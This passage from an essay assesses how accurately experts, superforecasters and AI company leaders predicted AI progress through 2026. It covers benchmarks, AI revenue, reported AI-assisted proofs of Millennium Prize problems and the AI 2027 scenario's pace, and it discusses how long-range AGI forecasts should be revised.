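Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, which made those forecasts too low. Splitting the difference is a reasonable way to handle such doubt, but the forecast will be off whichever trend holds. Todd also thinks he misread low scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to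 4% as a gain of two points, when on a new test it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The time-horizon forecasts have done worst, because progress overtook them so quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the highest measured 80% time horizon was an hour and a half. Within three weeks, METR published a figure about as high as the panelists expected for December. Part of the jump came from a delay in measurement, because Anthropic was already using the model METR measured.

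Revenue grew faster than nearly everyone forecast, including people who expected human-level AI within five years. Epoch AI considered whether the AI Digest forecasters had simply started from an outdated figure. Many of them assumed revenue would at most triple, which would have given $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. It actually grew 4.8-fold. This reverses the pattern found in a 2023 analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

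The errors went in both directions. The AI Digest forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He chose which of his past statements to grade and graded them himself, though the two clear misses he reports on the panel's questions were both forecasts of slower progress than occurred.

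### The Millennium Prize forecast

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved the problem. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can develop a point where the equations that describe it break down. OpenAI says that it can. The company published a written proof and a second version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

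Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. In some steps, the Lean version proves something weaker than the paper or uses a different argument. For example, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code needs five. Checking the Lean code therefore can't show that the paper is right. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code proves the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (November 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two separate proofs. A computer has checked a proof of the theorem, but mathematicians are still working through the paper that is supposed to explain it.

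Better evidence came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library ran the proof through several independent checking programs and certified, a day after its release, that it was correct and proved the right statement. Alpöge chose the approach, so this wasn't the work of AI alone, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*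 reports that he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day.

Nobody has won a prize for either problem. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A forecaster who predicted a prize, rather than a solution, may therefore have to wait until at least late 2028 for it to be awarded.

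The median forecast of 2054 was, on any sensible reading, about 28 years too late. How bad the forecast was depends on the probability it gave to earlier dates. If the yearly chance of success is constant, a median of 2054 implies a probability of about 4% by September 2026. That makes the result a large surprise, but about one in 25 events given that probability should happen. People now single out this forecast from a long survey because it was so wrong, and a fair score would include all the survey's other forecasts.

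Still, AI researchers weren't the only ones making such forecasts. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Forecasts that came too early

Before about 2020, the famous errors were predictions that AI would advance faster than it did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, until 1997.

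More recently, the heads of AI companies have predicted some advances too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later it wasn't, at least outside a few AI companies. Todd thinks their errors over the last 18 months were small, and estimates that things they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. That estimate is for events forecast a few months ahead, and taking three times as long as expected would matter much more for a ten-year forecast.

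The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027, the scenario it published in April 2025. A year after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the project's estimate was 70% to 90%. In the scenario, an AI much like the automated coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028.

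AI 2027 described the course its team thought was the single most likely, but their median forecasts were later, so by their own standards the scenario didn't fail when progress fell behind its schedule. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

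A pace of 80% so far is little evidence about the rest of the scenario, though, because up to now the scenario has mostly predicted that trends would continue. Its controversial claim is that progress will speed up enormously once AI takes over AI research, which it doesn't predict until later.

### From near milestones to a median of 2050

So far, people who forecast the near future well have not agreed about the far future. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The AI Digest survey gives a similar result for dates. Epoch AI compared the survey's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later and found the two groups about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

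One reason is that two people can expect the same test scores next year and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ mainly over how well benchmark scores measure AI's ability to do real work. Higher scores than expected count against a 2050 forecast based on slow AI progress. They count much less against the forecast of someone who always expected AI to do well on tests and badly at jobs.

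The size of the revision depends on how much of the remaining wait the faster progress affects. A forecaster in 2026 with a median of 2050 might come to believe that the abilities benchmarks measure are improving twice as fast as expected. If those abilities account for the whole 24-year wait, the median moves to 2038. If they account for half of it, and the rest is learning on the job, physical skill or something else that no test covers, it moves to 2044. If they account for a quarter, it moves only to 2047.

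The same forecaster could start instead from LEAP's curve, which gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a median of 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If they think the events of summer and autumn 2026 were three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2039 as if it is coming later, the 25% rises to 50% and the median moves to 2039. If they think those events were only one and a half times as likely, the median moves to about 2047. They should count only events after the panel answered in April and May, since the panelists already knew about earlier ones.

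The panelists changed their forecasts modestly in response to earlier surprises. In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which is reasonable if their earlier forecasts were as far off as their tournament record suggests.

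Most forecasters did not underestimate AI's economic effects. They expected it to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd, who expected the same, says that it has had little. This is weaker evidence for a late date than it may seem, because many people who forecast early dates expected it too. HLMI is also defined by what machines could do, so companies' slowness to use AI wouldn't count against it.

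The evidence does support one part of the case for 2050. An AI can score near the maximum on a test of research mathematics while the economy changes little, so such tests are a poor guide to how much of the world's work AI can do. AI revenue is a better guide, and it is still small, although it has grown faster than almost anyone expected. A hundred billion dollars a year is about 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays for work that people could do remotely. That share understates what AI does, since AI usually costs far less than a person for the same task, but it is small enough that someone could accept every result in this section and still expect the rest to take decades.

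The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will score 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98, both very poor. If he hasn't, both groups will score close to zero, and their scores will barely differ.
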